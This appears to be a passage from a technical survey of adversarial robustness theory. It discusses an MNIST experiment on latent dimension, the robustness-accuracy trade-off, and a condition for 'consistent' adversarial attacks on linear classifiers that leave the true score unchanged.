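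An experiment on MNIST gives weaker support. Javanmard and Mehrabi fitted mixtures of low-dimensional Gaussians to the digits 0 and 6, generated new images from them, and attacked the optimal classifier for those images. They increased the attack budget until the classifier changed its label for one chosen image of a 6. This took a budget of 22.6 with one latent dimension, 11 with ten, and 7 with a hundred, while a typical MNIST image has a length of only about 9. The trend agrees with the theory, but the attacks were designed to fool a separate neural network, so they probably overstate the classifier's robustness.

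### Perturbations that keep the true label

The trade-off between robustness and accuracy also depends on which perturbations count as attacks. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* constructs a data distribution for which no classifier can be both accurate and robust. Stutz and colleagues object that the attacker in this example changes the true label. In their two-dimensional version, the first coordinate equals the label with probability 0.9, and the second is Gaussian with mean $3y$ and variance 1. The attacker can move the second coordinate by 6, for example from 3 to −3. After that move, the negative label is about seven million times as probable as the positive one, even if the first coordinate is still positive, so the classifier should change its answer.

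Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2026), in *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, define a consistent attack as one that changes the classifier's prediction but leaves the true score unchanged. If the true score is $w_*^\top x$, the perturbation must be perpendicular to $w_*$. Let $\hat w$ be the classifier's weights and $\hat w_{\text{mis}}$ the part of them perpendicular to $w_*$. A consistent attack with an $\ell_2$ budget of $\varepsilon$ exists if and only if

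$$\varepsilon\,\|\hat w_{\text{mis}}\|_2 \;\ge\; |\hat w^\top x|.$$

A classifier perfectly aligned with the true rule has no such weakness, no matter how small its margins are. When labels have no noise, a consistent attacker with budget $\varepsilon$ causes as many errors as an unrestricted one with budget $\varepsilon\,\|\hat w_{\text{mis}}\|_2/\|\hat w\|_2$. For example, if the cosine of the angle between $\hat w$ and $w_*$ is 0.9, the effective budget is $0.44\,\varepsilon$. More training data improves the alignment, and the error falls faster under consistent attacks than under unrestricted ones.

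This definition is stricter than requiring the label to stay the same. The signal attack of Clarysse and colleagues preserves the label but weakens the true score, so it is not consistent under this definition. The attack along the noise coordinates is consistent, and training against it improved accuracy in the example above.

Within the data subspace, a restricted attacker can make perturbations that change the true score and perturbations that don't. If $w_*$ lies in the subspace, perturbations orthogonal to the subspace never change the true score, so any that fools the classifier reveals a real error. In the three-weight example with $\hat w = (3,0,4)$, suppose the first coordinate alone determines the true score. The data lie in the plane of the first two axes, where the classifier agrees with the true rule. The restricted attack can lower the margin only by changing the true score,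 so a consistent attacker confined to the plane cannot lower it. Along the third axis, however, a consistent perturbation of length 0.5 is enough to reach the decision boundary from a margin of 2, and restricted training would never reveal this error.

Tests in latent space can also miss changes that make a classifier worse. Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro also analyse inputs of the form $x = Fz + u$, where the matrix $F$ places a latent code $z$ in a larger input space and $u$ is random noise in every input direction. An attacker who can change only $z$ cannot use the classifier's weights in directions that $F$ does not reach. The noise still acts through those weights, making the typical score larger and harder for a latent attack to reverse. Increasing these weights therefore lowers the chance that a consistent latent attack exists, but it also makes the classifier noisier and more vulnerable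 to an attacker who can alter the input directly.
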